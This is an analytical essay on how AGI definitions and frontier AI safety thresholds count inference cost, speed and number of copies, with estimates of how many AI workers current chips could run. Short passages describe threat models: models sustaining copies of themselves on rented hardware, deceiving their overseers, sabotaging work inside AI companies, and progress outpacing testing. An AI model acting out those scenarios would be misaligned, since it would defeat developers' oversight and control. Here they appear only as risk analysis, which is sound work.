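2. Give them the new AI to use throughout their work, and a reasonable time to get used to it, such as six months.
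3. Let the company spend as much on running the AI as it spends on salaries.
4. Work out how many times faster the staff in step 1 would have to work to be equally useful for making more powerful AI.

If the answer is three, the system is a "3x AI".

Step 3 makes this a measure of cost as well as skill. A company with 1,000 research engineers who each earn $500,000 a year, or about $260 an hour, has a payroll of $500 million, so it may spend another $500 million on AI. That would buy about 130,000 human-equivalent workers from A, or 130 for every engineer, but only about 130 in total from B, or one for every eight engineers. If B's work is as useful as the engineers' own, the company becomes about 13% more productive. A could raise productivity many times over, though not by a factor of 130, because people have to decide what the workers should do and some steps have to wait for others. A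 and B would therefore be at very different levels of labor acceleration, even though they are equally skilled.

The spending limit also stops a model that is expensive to run from getting a high rating just because somebody is willing to pay for it. But setting the limit at payroll is somewhat arbitrary. If the company in the example had spent ten times its payroll on B, it would have had 1,300 extra workers instead of 130.

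The labor acceleration from a 5x AI wouldn't necessarily make research go five times faster, because AI research also needs computing power for experiments. If a team spends half its time waiting for experiments to finish, even infinitely fast staff could only double its pace.

Greenblatt deliberately leaves out these compute bottlenecks. People disagree about how much a shortage of computing power slows research, and about how much progress comes from better algorithms rather than more hardware. If a capability level depended on the overall speed of progress, two people could agree about everything an AI can do and still put it at different levels. He uses the levels mostly to discuss misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) and what to do about it, so he wants them to depend as little as possible on outside circumstances.

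He acknowledges that labor acceleration only partly achieves this. Wages and chip prices are outside circumstances too, and both affect how much AI the money spent on payroll could buy. Leaving out the bottlenecks is also a drawback when the worry is that AI will improve faster than anyone can test it. In that case we want to know the pace of progress, and we can't work that out from a labor figure without a model of the bottlenecks.

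### Thirty times as many, thirty times as fast

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" by cost, speed and number of copies together. The term marks the point when AI takes over programming at a leading AI company in AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 about how AI might develop over the following years. A company has a superhuman coder if it could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing the coding tasks in AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed here means how quickly tasks are finished, so an agent can qualify by taking fewer steps as well as by writing faster. The agents don't have to decide which experiments are worth running.

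This is much more demanding than it may look. If the company in our example spends $10 billion a year on compute, 5% of that is again $500 million. With that budget, it would have to run 30,000 agents, each doing as much as 30 of its best engineers, for a total equal to the work of 900,000 people. An hour's worth of human work could then cost no more than about 29 cents, and an agent would have to finish it in two minutes. Model A costs $2 for the same amount of work, so it would be about seven times too expensive even if it could do every coding task perfectly.

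Lifland and Jurkovic summarize the requirement as 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper than the best people. In this example, an hour of an agent's time has to be 30 times cheaper than an hour of a person's, but because the agent also works 30 times faster, a finished task has to be 900 times cheaper.

Because the definition depends on a company's budget and staff, the same model can qualify at one company and not at another. If our company had 100 engineers instead of 1,000, it would need the work of only 90,000 people, and A could supply that for $500 million. A company could also meet the definition by buying more chips, without the model becoming any more capable.

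One strength of Lifland and Jurkovic's approach is that it treats most of the economics as a separate step. One of their two forecasting methods uses a list of increasingly hard milestones. The AI first does month-long software projects at the same cost and speed as a person, then handles very large codebases, then works from only vague instructions. It has to reach 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers only near the end. Their central estimates for that step ranged from six months to a little over a year.

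They also modify METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI completes at a given success rate. In their version, the AI must also finish at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. This did not change METR's results, because METR had spent less on running the models than paying people would have cost.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, included speed and copies but not price when he described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The AI he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. As in Karnofsky's argument, the available computing power is the hardware used for training. That hardware can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. It's not obvious whether the millions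 of copies are a requirement or just what Amodei expects to follow from building such a model, though a model with the same skills that could run only fifty copies at a time would hardly fit the word "country".

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, counts the human experts a system can outperform rather than copies of the system. He calls a system a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. A one-month AGI, for example, beats most experts who have a month. He extends this to a (t, n)-AGI, which beats n experts working together for time t. He suggests that a superintelligence, on this scale, could outdo all eight billion people working together for a year.

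This fits Karnofsky's worry well, since it measures an AI's abilities against those of a large organization. The result counts whether one brilliant copy or a million ordinary ones produce it. But unless it sets a budget, it can't separate A from B, because an owner with enough money and chips could match just as many people with B as with A. It also assumes that more people do better work, but for some tasks, such as finding one clever idea, a hundred experts may not do much better than the best of them.

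### From the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder

In December 2025 AI Futures, the group behind AI 2027, replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder as its main coding milestone. An AI is an Automated Coder if a leading AI project could remove all its human coders, use 5% of its compute to run the AI, and still go as fast as it would with those coders and no AI.

In effect, an AI reaches this milestone when the project would move at the same speed whether the company laid off its human coders or switched off its coding AI.

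AI Futures says that the new milestone has a "weaker efficiency requirement". In our example, the AI has to replace 1,000 engineers for $500 million, so it could cost up to $260 for each hour of human work it replaces, compared with 29 cents for the superhuman coder. If A and B could both do all the engineers' work, A would qualify as an Automated Coder well under budget, while B would supply only 130 of the 1,000 workers needed.

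AI Futures made a similar change to its next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. AI 2027 also required this AI to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous than the best human researchers. Now it must be able both to take over coding and to judge which experiments are worth running as well as a team whose members all match the top researcher. It gets only 1% of the company's compute for judging experiments, because companies currently spend less human labor on choosing them than on writing code.

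The indifference test settles some awkward questions. Nobody has to decide how many agents are enough, how fast each must be or how to count a task the AI does badly. A weakness matters only as much as it slows the project down. Ten thousand slow, mediocre agents could pass, and so could five hundred fast, excellent ones. The test also imagines putting the AI into a project as it is today, so a company can't reach the milestone just by buying more chips next year. (A reader does have to decide which year "today" refers to.)

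But the same flexibility makes it unclear which kind of AI has arrived. The ten thousand agents and the five hundred excellent ones may speed up AI research by the same amount. The five hundred are probably more dangerous, though, if the task is breaking into a well-defended company, where one alarm could end the attempt.

The test also compares people alone with AI alone, although companies use them together. Suppose a company's coders could produce 100 units of work a month without AI, the AI could produce 60 without the coders, and the two together produce 400. The AI fails the test because the company would rather keep its coders than the AI. Yet the AI has already quadrupled the company's code output, and on Greenblatt's measure it would be roughly a 4x AI if the coders were the company's whole staff.

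No company is likely to fire all its coders to find out whether the AI passes, so somebody has to guess. Guessing gets harder as the job changes. When engineers spend most of their day instructing agents and checking their work, it isn't clear who counts as a coder, or whether the remaining managers may instruct the agents instead. The comparison with people working without AI is also becoming harder to imagine. Engineers who have relied on AI for years may be slower without it than they used to be, which would make the test easier to pass.

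AI Futures has its own version of TED-AI, in which the AI must be able to do 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs at the same time using half of the country's AI computing power. It doesn't have to do all the jobs at once, because there might not be enough chips for that many copies. Greenblatt's version limits the cost of each task, while this one limits the total computing power for many jobs done at once, so an AI could meet one definition but not the other.

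| Definition | Cost | Speed | Copies | Whose budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile levels of AGI | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | None |
| AGI as a well-educated adult's abilities | Not counted | One tenth of the score | Not counted | None |
| Replacement AI | More affordable than people | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| High-level machine intelligence, with cost clause | Cheaper than human workers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
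| Readily automatable task | Profitable to automate | Set-up within a year | Not stated | The organization that would use the AI |
| TED-AI (Greenblatt) | At most 5 times a top expert's | At least twice a top expert's | Not stated | Not stated |
| Labor acceleration | AI spending up to total salaries | Included in the result | Included in the result | An AI company |
| Superhuman coder | 5% of compute | 30 times the best engineer's | 30 for each engineer | An AI company |
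| Country of geniuses in a datacenter | Not stated | 10 to 100 times a person's | Millions | The owner of the computers that trained the AI |
| (t, n)-AGI | Not counted | Sets the people's time, t | Counts people matched, n, not copies | None |
| Automated Coder | 5% of compute | Any, if the project keeps pace | Any, if the project keeps pace | A present-day AI company |
| TED-AI (December 2025 version) | Half of US AI computing power | Not stated | Enough for a tenth of the jobs | The United States |

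## What do developers' danger thresholds say about cost and scale?

Leaving cost out of a definition may change the year in which a forecaster expects a milestone, or which model a company has to protect under its danger threshold. For example, a threshold with a cost clause might not apply to an expensive model until that model became much cheaper to run.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published safety policies for their most advanced models. Of the four whose thresholds are most relevant here, Google DeepMind and Meta include cost in some of their thresholds, while Anthropic and OpenAI have relied more on how fast AI research is moving.

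### Google DeepMind's cost clause

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest clause about cost. The company sets thresholds by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. A model reaches "ML R&D automation level 1", a threshold for machine learning research, when it can do all the work of any Google team that is trying to make AI more capable, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

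For a model at this level, Google DeepMind recommends its strictest protection for the weights, Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND. It reasons that anyone with the model and "adequate computational resources" might soon reach far more dangerous capabilities. So the danger depends on how much computing power a thief has, but the threshold doesn't specify an amount.

In the last section's example, an engineer cost about $260 an hour. At $2 an hour, A would easily meet the cost clause. B would cost nearly eight times as much as the engineer, so it seems to fail the clause. But the framework doesn't define "all-inclusive", and a research team spends money on more than salaries.

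A team of ten researchers might earn $5 million a year in total, while the same amount of work from B would cost about $38 million. If the team also uses $50 million of computing a year for its experiments, and B would need just as much, the totals are $55 million for the people and $88 million for B. B then costs only 1.6 times as much, which somebody could reasonably call comparable. The more a team spends on experiments, the less the cost of running the AI matters to this threshold.

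The clause also doesn't specify a speed. An AI might do a team's one-year project for the same money but take three years, and it isn't clear whether that would count as automating the team's work. The number of teams the company must be able to replace at once is also unspecified, so a company with enough chips to replace one team could have a model at the same level as a company with enough to replace a thousand.

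The framework's six other levels have no cost clause, though some depend on cost indirectly. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers help for "low to medium resourced actors". In the earlier example, an attacker with $20,000 could afford expert guidance from A but not from B, so a careful evaluator might put only A at this level. The cyber level requires enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Cheaper attacks could raise expected harm by making attacks more common, but evaluators could disagree about whether to count this.

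Google DeepMind considers the size of a deployment only after a model has reached a capability level. It then estimates the risk that remains with its safeguards in place, taking into account that a small private release may be much less dangerous than a large public one. This makes sense for copies that run on Google's own servers, because Google can limit them. It does less to protect against theft, since a thief decides how many copies to run.

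The company also tries to use "appropriate" inference compute when it tests a model, but it gives no figure. A larger compute budget can greatly change the result. Version 3.1 added inference compute to the description of these tests. The description had previously mentioned only scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work) and other enhancements.

However, the framework doesn't fully account for falling costs. To decide whether to assess a later version of a model again, Google DeepMind looks for new capabilities or better performance, considering factors such as the model's size, the kinds of data it handles and its benchmark scores. If better chips made B as cheap to run as A, B could cross the automation threshold without any change in its scores. Version 3.0 had at least listed efficiency among the things the company's general evaluations covered.

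### How the wording changed

The cost clause goes back to the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, but its wording has changed twice.

| Version | Cost of automating AI research | Cost of cyberattacks | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | "at a fraction of human labor costs" | Only in the reasons for a threshold | A model that can sustain more copies of itself |
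| 2.0, February 2025 | "at a competitive cost" | Reduced "drastically", or at least tenfold | No threshold |
| 3.0, September 2025 | "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" | Not mentioned | No threshold |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Same as 3.0 | Not mentioned | No threshold |

A model that did a $260-an-hour engineer's work for $200 would have comparable costs, but few people would call $200 "a fraction" of $260. The current wording therefore applies earlier than the original did. I think this is the safer choice because AI workers don't have to be cheaper than people to be useful in large numbers. A company that can't find another thousand good researchers might pay just as much for AI ones, and could add them as fast as it could get chips.

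The baseline has changed too. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) compared the AI's cost with that of "humans augmented by AI tools". If such tools let researchers do twice as much, each piece of their work costs half as much, and a fully automated team has to halve its costs to compete. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't specify whether the people in the comparison have AI tools.

The 2024 framework also had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". Google DeepMind feared that a shortage of resources would do little to limit such a model. The threshold doesn't set a price or a number of copies, but it does include cost, because a copy that can't earn its server's rent can't sustain itself. Version 2.0 dropped this threshold and introduced others for models that might deceive the people overseeing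 them. Those thresholds depend on what a model can work out and conceal.

Version 2.0 went furthest in using cost to define cyber threats. A model reached one of its two cyber thresholds if it cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks at least tenfold. By the attacker's calculation described earlier, an attack that had cost $1 million would then be profitable against any target expected to yield more than $100,000. Version 3.0 replaced the tenfold reduction with expected harm. That is closer to what people worry about, since cheap attacks may do little damage if defenders automate too, but it's much harder to measure.

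The threshold for faster AI progress changed in a way that matters more for the number of copies:

- **2024:** the model "could" significantly speed up research at a leading lab "if deployed widely", for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.
- **February 2025:** the model "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024.
- **Since September 2025:** the model "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. There is no example figure.

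The 2024 wording would have required a company running ten copies of A to consider what ten thousand could do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) introduced wording under which the same company could see no acceleration and conclude that it was below the threshold. Measured acceleration is better evidence than a guess, but a developer can measure it only after it has begun. A thief with more chips could also get more out of the model than its developer had.

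Google DeepMind relies partly on its own progress because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into AI research than it does. That assumption is fair for most thieves but weaker for a government with large data centers.

Version 3.1 made a similar change to the rules for using a model inside the company. Version 3.0 required a safety review before "large scale" internal deployment of a model at one of the AI research thresholds. Version 3.1 requires one before "high-risk" internal deployment, such as building security systems or automating AI research. The new rule is better suited to sabotage, since one copy in the wrong place may be enough to carry it out. The rule less clearly covers thousands of copies doing ordinary office work.

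### A cost clause without a cost test

METR has written an example policy that developers can adapt, though it warns in the November 2025 draft that it doesn't believe the policy reduces risks to acceptable levels. Still, the drafts show how a cost clause can become ineffective when someone turns it into a test.

The first 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* has a threshold for AI that can carry out cyberattacks on the scale of a government's. The threshold applies only if the attacks cost about as much as hiring human experts to do the same, or less. The August and November versions keep this condition but widen the threshold to "damaging cyberattacks" in general.

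The August draft also adds a test, under which a model reaches the threshold when it can solve half of a set of hacking challenges that would each take a typical expert eight hours. The test has no cost limit. One attempt at such a challenge would cost $16 on A and $16,000 on B, while an expert charging $100 an hour would cost $800. Since the models fail half the time, an attacker would need two attempts on average for each success, at a cost of $32 with A and $32,000 with B. B passes the test but is forty times too expensive to meet the threshold that the test is meant to measure.

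The November draft adds a higher threshold for sophisticated attacks that last several days, which it tests with 40-hour challenges and which has no cost clause. There's a good argument for leaving the clause out, because few people can run such attacks. A government that couldn't hire enough of them might be willing to pay more for B than an expert's wage.

For AI research, the first draft borrowed the idea of replacing entry-level researchers "at a fraction of human labor costs". The later drafts dropped that phrase. In November the threshold was either completing half of a set of machine learning projects that take experts at least 40 hours, or more than doubling researchers' speed. METR explains that doubling means speeding up AI development as much as if all the company's researchers worked twice as fast. This speed criterion is close to Greenblatt's labor acceleration but has no spending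 limit, so a company could reach it with B if it paid enough.

METR deals with quantity mainly through safeguards. At the higher cyber threshold, for instance, a developer would have to set usage limits that prevent customers from running sustained attacks. The November draft mentions copies in its threshold for sabotage inside an AI company. The warning signs include "better coordination with other instances" and being able to benefit much more from extra inference compute than August 2025 systems could. The draft doesn't specify how many instances or how much compute.

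### Cheaper or faster

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes and describes scenarios that could lead to them. A model reaches the "high" threshold if releasing it could contribute substantially to one of these scenarios. All three cyber scenarios involve attacks that take "significantly less cost and/or time" than they would without advanced AI.

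The words "and/or" mean that a system can meet this threshold without being as cheap as people. One of Meta's scenarios involves finding and exploiting flaws in popular software that would take a team of experts at least a month to find. If five experts each work 160 hours at $100 an hour, they cost $80,000. The same 800 hours of work cost $1,600 from A and $1.6 million from B. B costs twenty times as much as the experts, but it would still fit the scenario if many copies could divide up the search and finish in a day, because of the time saved.

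This makes sense when an attack's speed makes it dangerous, as when an attacker has to use a flaw before defenders fix it. It also means that a buyer can sometimes get the dangerous capability by paying to run more copies. Meta compares the attack with what would be feasible without advanced AI, so the threshold doesn't become harder to meet as attackers use more AI tools.

Cost also affects which harms the policy covers. Meta includes an outcome only if, among other things, it is "net new", meaning that it cannot currently be brought about with existing tools at that scale, by that kind of attacker or for that cost. A sharp fall in price could therefore create a new danger even if expert criminals could already carry out every step.

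Meta comes closest to a number in its scenario for large-scale fraud, which includes the example of an AI that can create and manage "tens of thousands" of realistic accounts. But the number of accounts doesn't determine the number of copies needed. One copy might run a hundred accounts that each send a message a day, while a hundred live conversations might need a hundred copies.

The chemical and biological scenarios do not include cost as a condition. They distinguish attackers by skill and resources, from small groups with little training to well-funded teams of experts. In one loss-of-control scenario, AI development speeds up until new capabilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them. A company that needed six weeks to test a model could cope with a major advance every eight weeks but not every four. This scenario fits the concern about untested systems, and whether it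 occurs depends on the speed of testing as much as on the AI.

Meta also promises to report the time and resources it spends on its tests. If it gives enough detail, readers could tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the testing budget ran out.

### Measuring the speed of progress

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used the pace of AI development as a threshold, which counts cost and copies only through their effect.

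Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025 and since replaced, had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. That threshold had no cost clause, so A and B could both have reached it. The higher threshold was for AI that dramatically sped up progress, so that one year brought as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024.

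Anthropic measured this in effective compute, which combines training computation with improvements in algorithms. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one year would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. B could contribute to such a jump only if somebody paid for very many copies. Somebody would also have to work out how much of the jump came from AI researchers and how much from buying more chips.

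Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets a "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. One way to reach it is to make major improvements between model generations in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, such as four weeks instead of 20, and sustain that pace for several months.

A shortage of chips could prevent this even if the AI were extremely capable. The team in the earlier example, which spends half its time waiting for experiments, could never become five times faster through better AI labor alone. OpenAI partly avoids the problem by also counting the threshold as reached if an AI agent does research better than human scientists.

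OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", comes close to specifying a number of copies. A model reaches it if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. With 1,000 researchers, that would be the work of 1,000 extra engineers, which would cost about $3.8 million a year with A and $3.8 billion with B. OpenAI doesn't set a spending limit, but a company is unlikely to see such an effect from B without spending billions.

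A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks if it removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from operating on a larger scale. It can do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful software flaws and ways to exploit them. OpenAI doesn't specify how many attacks would count or require them to be affordable, although an automated attack that costs more than a human team would charge removes a bottleneck only for attackers who can't hire the team.

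### What European law counts

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies mainly on training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act classifies models with such capabilities as having "systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties. The training total doesn't include inference compute, so A and B could be on the same side of the threshold even though one costs a thousand times as much to run as the other.

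Annex XIII of the Act lists other factors regulators can consider, including a model's autonomy, scalability and number of users. Regulators presume that a model has a large effect on the European market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of users is a rough guide to how widely a model could cause harm, but it doesn't reliably show how many copies are running. If 10,000 businesses each used a model for an hour a day, about 420 copies would be running on average. A company that ran 30,000 agents around the clock would count as one business user.

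The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they are meeting their duties, deals more directly with how a model runs. METR, which based its later drafts mainly on the Code, includes "compute parallelization", the number of users and interactions with other AI systems among the circumstances a developer should consider. The Code also asks developers to give their testers enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and to match the efforts that realistic attackers could make, but it doesn't set a budget. A realistic budget might be $10,000 for a criminal gang and $100 million for a government, so the test's budget depends largely on the choice of attacker.

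### Whose cost, and when?

None of these companies' thresholds, and neither of the European texts, sets a number of instances or a dollar limit on the cost of a task. Where cost appears, it is relative to human workers or to an attack without advanced AI. Companies therefore don't have to update their policies whenever wages or chip prices change, but this leaves open whose cost they should use. At DeepSeek's list-price markup of about six and a half times, a model that cost its developer $200 an hour to run would cost a customer about $1,300 an hour. It would be cheaper than an engineer at $260 an hour for the developer, or for a thief with their own chips, but not for the customer.

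A cost clause based on today's cost would also leave B's weights less protected until B became cheap to run. If someone stole them before then, the developer couldn't get them back when the price fell. A cost clause may therefore be reasonable for deciding when to release a model through a service that the developer can switch off, but dangerous for deciding when to start guarding the weights.

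## How many copies of a model can be run at once?

A regulator who wanted to include the number of copies in a threshold would first need to know how many copies a company, a government or a thief could run. AI companies rarely publish this, so outsiders estimate it by dividing the available computing power by the amount one AI worker needs. Their estimates vary enormously, mainly because nobody is sure what that amount is.

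### The counting formula

The usual calculation is:

human-equivalent workers = tokens a fleet can produce per day / tokens needed for one human working day

A fleet here means all the instances that one operator runs. If a fleet produces a billion tokens a day, and the model takes a million tokens to do what a person does in a working day, the fleet does the work of 1,000 people.

The number of instances is a different figure, which depends on how fast each one writes:

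instances running at once = tokens the fleet produces per second / tokens each instance produces per second

A fleet that writes a billion tokens a day writes about 11,600 a second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses 35 tokens a second as a rough minimum for a service that users find acceptable. At that speed, the fleet consists of about 330 instances, each writing about 3 million tokens in 24 hours. If a person's working day takes 1 million tokens, each instance does the work of three people. If a working day took 9 million tokens instead, each instance would do a third of one person's work.

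### Seven million workers at OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI used the first formula to estimate how many workers OpenAI could run with GPT-5. It estimated the number of tokens per day in two ways, from OpenAI's chips and from its customers' usage.

OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, and used roughly 480,000 of these to run models rather than train them. These could do about 10^25 operations a day, allowing for time spent idle or waiting. That is enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day, at 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Usage figures give a similar number. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which comes to 16 trillion tokens if the average message takes 4,000. Epoch AI added a quarter as much for businesses that use GPT-5 in their own software, for a total of 20 trillion.

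Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI thought this plausible because Google's models were processing about 35 trillion a day. But in 2026 it noted that a newer Google figure very likely includes both the text the models read and the text they write. If the 2025 figure also included both, and Google's models read eight tokens for each one they wrote, they were writing only about 4 trillion a day.

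Epoch AI also estimated the tokens in a working day in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token accomplishes as much as a token of human thought, which may be wrong. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 used on METR's hour-long software tasks, which implies 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

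Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The interval is wide because the uncertainties multiply. The highest estimate of daily tokens is ten times the lowest, and the highest estimate of the tokens equivalent to a working day is 33 times the lowest. Combining the extremes gives a range from 1.25 million to more than 400 million workers. Even if OpenAI published its exact token count, most of this uncertainty would remain.

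Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. But the figure applies only to tasks GPT-5 can do. If a model fails at a task no matter how many tokens it uses, the formula can't be applied. The estimate also treats a working day as eight separate one-hour tasks. A single eight-hour task may need more than eight times the tokens of a one-hour task, since the model has more to keep track of and more mistakes to recover from.

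### What a working day takes

Later figures help a little, but they also show that a token count depends heavily on whether it includes the tokens a model reads or only those it writes. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes a paper on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that both human experts and AI agents attempted. In an eight-hour run, an agent wrote about 499,000 tokens on average but read about 29 million. The run cost about $123, compared with roughly $1,855 for a human expert.

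The 499,000 tokens of writing fall between Epoch AI's two estimates for a working day. If reading counts too, the total is several times higher than either estimate. A model reads faster than it writes because it can process a whole passage at once, but reading still takes up chip time. An eight-hour run may not achieve as much as an expert does in eight hours, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many tokens a worker's output requires.

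Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI estimates included about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. Both figures are within the range of 0.8 to 8 million, but they measure how much AI an engineer uses, not how much it would take to replace one. A million tokens might save an engineer anywhere from ten minutes to a week of work.

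Milkweed works from cost, so it doesn't have to choose a number of tokens. At the prices in METR's tests, an hour of expert work took about $6 of computing, or half an hour on an H100. The world had about 4 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia at the end of 2024, which could do 8 million hours of work every hour. Milkweed compares this with a billion knowledge workers and concludes that AI could add about 1% to the workforce. But chips can run all day, so over 24 hours they would do as much as 24 million people working eight-hour days, or about 2.4% of the workforce.

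At Milkweed's rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents would supply about 2.9 million workers. That is less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate but well within its interval. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates draw on METR's tests of software work, and neither shows how many tokens a day of legal or managerial work would take.

### Dividing by the brain

Before models could do enough work to measure, forecasters estimated how much computation the human brain performs and assumed that an AI worker would need about the same. The usual figure is 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would be enough to run about 116,000 AI workers, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

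This is about a seventieth of its 7 million estimate. (Epoch AI describes the gap as around 500-fold, but its two numbers give 70.) Working hours explain some of the gap. The 116,000 brains would run day and night, so they would do the work of nearly 350,000 people on eight-hour days, which leaves a gap of about 20-fold.

The remaining difference is easier to understand in tokens. A second of brain activity, at 10^15 operations, is as much computation as GPT-5 uses to produce 1,700 to 10,000 tokens. The brain method therefore allows each AI worker 48 million to 290 million tokens per working day, far more than GPT-5 needs for the tasks it can do. A future model able to do every part of a person's job might need far more tokens than GPT-5, so the brain method could still be more accurate for the kind of AI that worries people most. However, estimates of the brain's computation are also very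 uncertain, and an AI might not need as much.

### From training to running

Karnofsky's several hundred million copies come from a similar calculation, which starts from the computing power used to train the model. Karnofsky took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computation needed for AI that could transform the world. He assumed that training such an AI around 2036 would take 10^30 operations, and that each copy would use 10^14 operations a second:

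10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky assumes that each copy needs a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Changing only that assumption to match the central estimate would cut the number of copies to 30 million, though Karnofsky notes that using all of the report's central assumptions would give a higher total than his.

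The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the chips used for it could run about 300 million copies. If it took 100 days, the company must have had 3.65 times as many chips, which could run nearly 1.2 billion copies.

Amodei uses the same reasoning when he describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he adds that slow software or the physical world might limit the copies. An instance that waits an hour for a laboratory result gains little from writing a report in ten seconds.

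This method is useful for models that don't exist yet, because it needs only two numbers. But a company's largest training run may be a poor guide to how many chips it has for running models. In 2025, OpenAI's inference chips could do 10^25 operations in a day, which is the EU AI Act's threshold for an entire training run. A company might also reach human-level work with less training by letting a model reason for longer before answering. Each copy would then take more computation to run, so the same chips would support fewer copies.

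### Why long texts reduce the number of copies

All the methods so far treat computing power as a single quantity. Chips also have to read data from memory, and this often limits how many copies can run. A chip reads the model's weights once per step for all the instances running on it. But each instance also has its own KV cache, a stored record of the text it has processed. The chip has to read that cache again for every new token, and instances working on different texts can't share it.

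Epoch AI worked through an example in which Kimi K2.6 runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model has a trillion parameters and publicly available weights, and it scores about as high as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Its weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the record of an 8,500-token text takes up about 0.28 gigabytes, so reading the records takes as long as reading the weights when about 1,800 instances are running. With 128,000-token texts, each record would take up about 4.2 gigabytes, and only about 120 instances would be needed to reach that point.

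Suppose each instance reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000. With B instances sharing the rack, the time in milliseconds to finish one answer for each of them is approximately:

time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The first expression is the time the chips spend on arithmetic, and the second is the time they spend moving data. Moving data takes longer until about 870 instances share the rack. Beyond that, arithmetic takes longer, and adding instances doesn't increase the total number of tokens the rack produces per second. With texts of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches that limit at about 130 instances.

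### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

Once the rack is at full output, doubling the number of instances halves the speed of each. With fewer instances, changing their number affects their speed much less. By the formula above, going from 870 instances to 87 makes each one only 43% faster and cuts the rack's total output by 86%.

On real hardware, running DeepSeek R1 faster also reduces the number of sessions a budget can cover. At the SemiAnalysis prices in the first section, a budget that buys 10,000 sessions at 39 tokens a second buys only about 3,700 at 50.

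Whether it is better to run more copies at a lower speed depends on the work. 10,000 slow copies are clearly better for searching thousands of programs for flaws. An attacker who has to finish before a defender repairs one flaw might prefer the 3,700 faster copies. A claim that a company can run a million copies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how fast each copy runs.

### The world's supply of tokens

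Epoch AI extended the Kimi K2.6 example to all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These 3.4 million chips, in about 48,000 racks, made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI lowered its estimate for a GB200 rack on short texts to about 400,000 tokens a second after adjusting the theoretical speeds to match 111 real test runs.

The table shows its results for three lengths of text. The last two columns are calculated from those results, assuming that each instance generates 35 tokens a second and that a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million output tokens, as it did for GPT-5.

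| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output tokens per second, all racks | Instances per rack | Human-equivalent workers, all racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | about 12,000 | 216 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | about 3,600 | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | about 300 | 5 to 54 million |

The same chips can run 40 times as many instances on short texts as on long ones. This matters because the most worrying tasks, such as running a research project or breaking into a large company, tend to involve a lot of text. Epoch AI considers 25,000 tokens typical for a request from a coding agent, but a long session can reach several hundred thousand.

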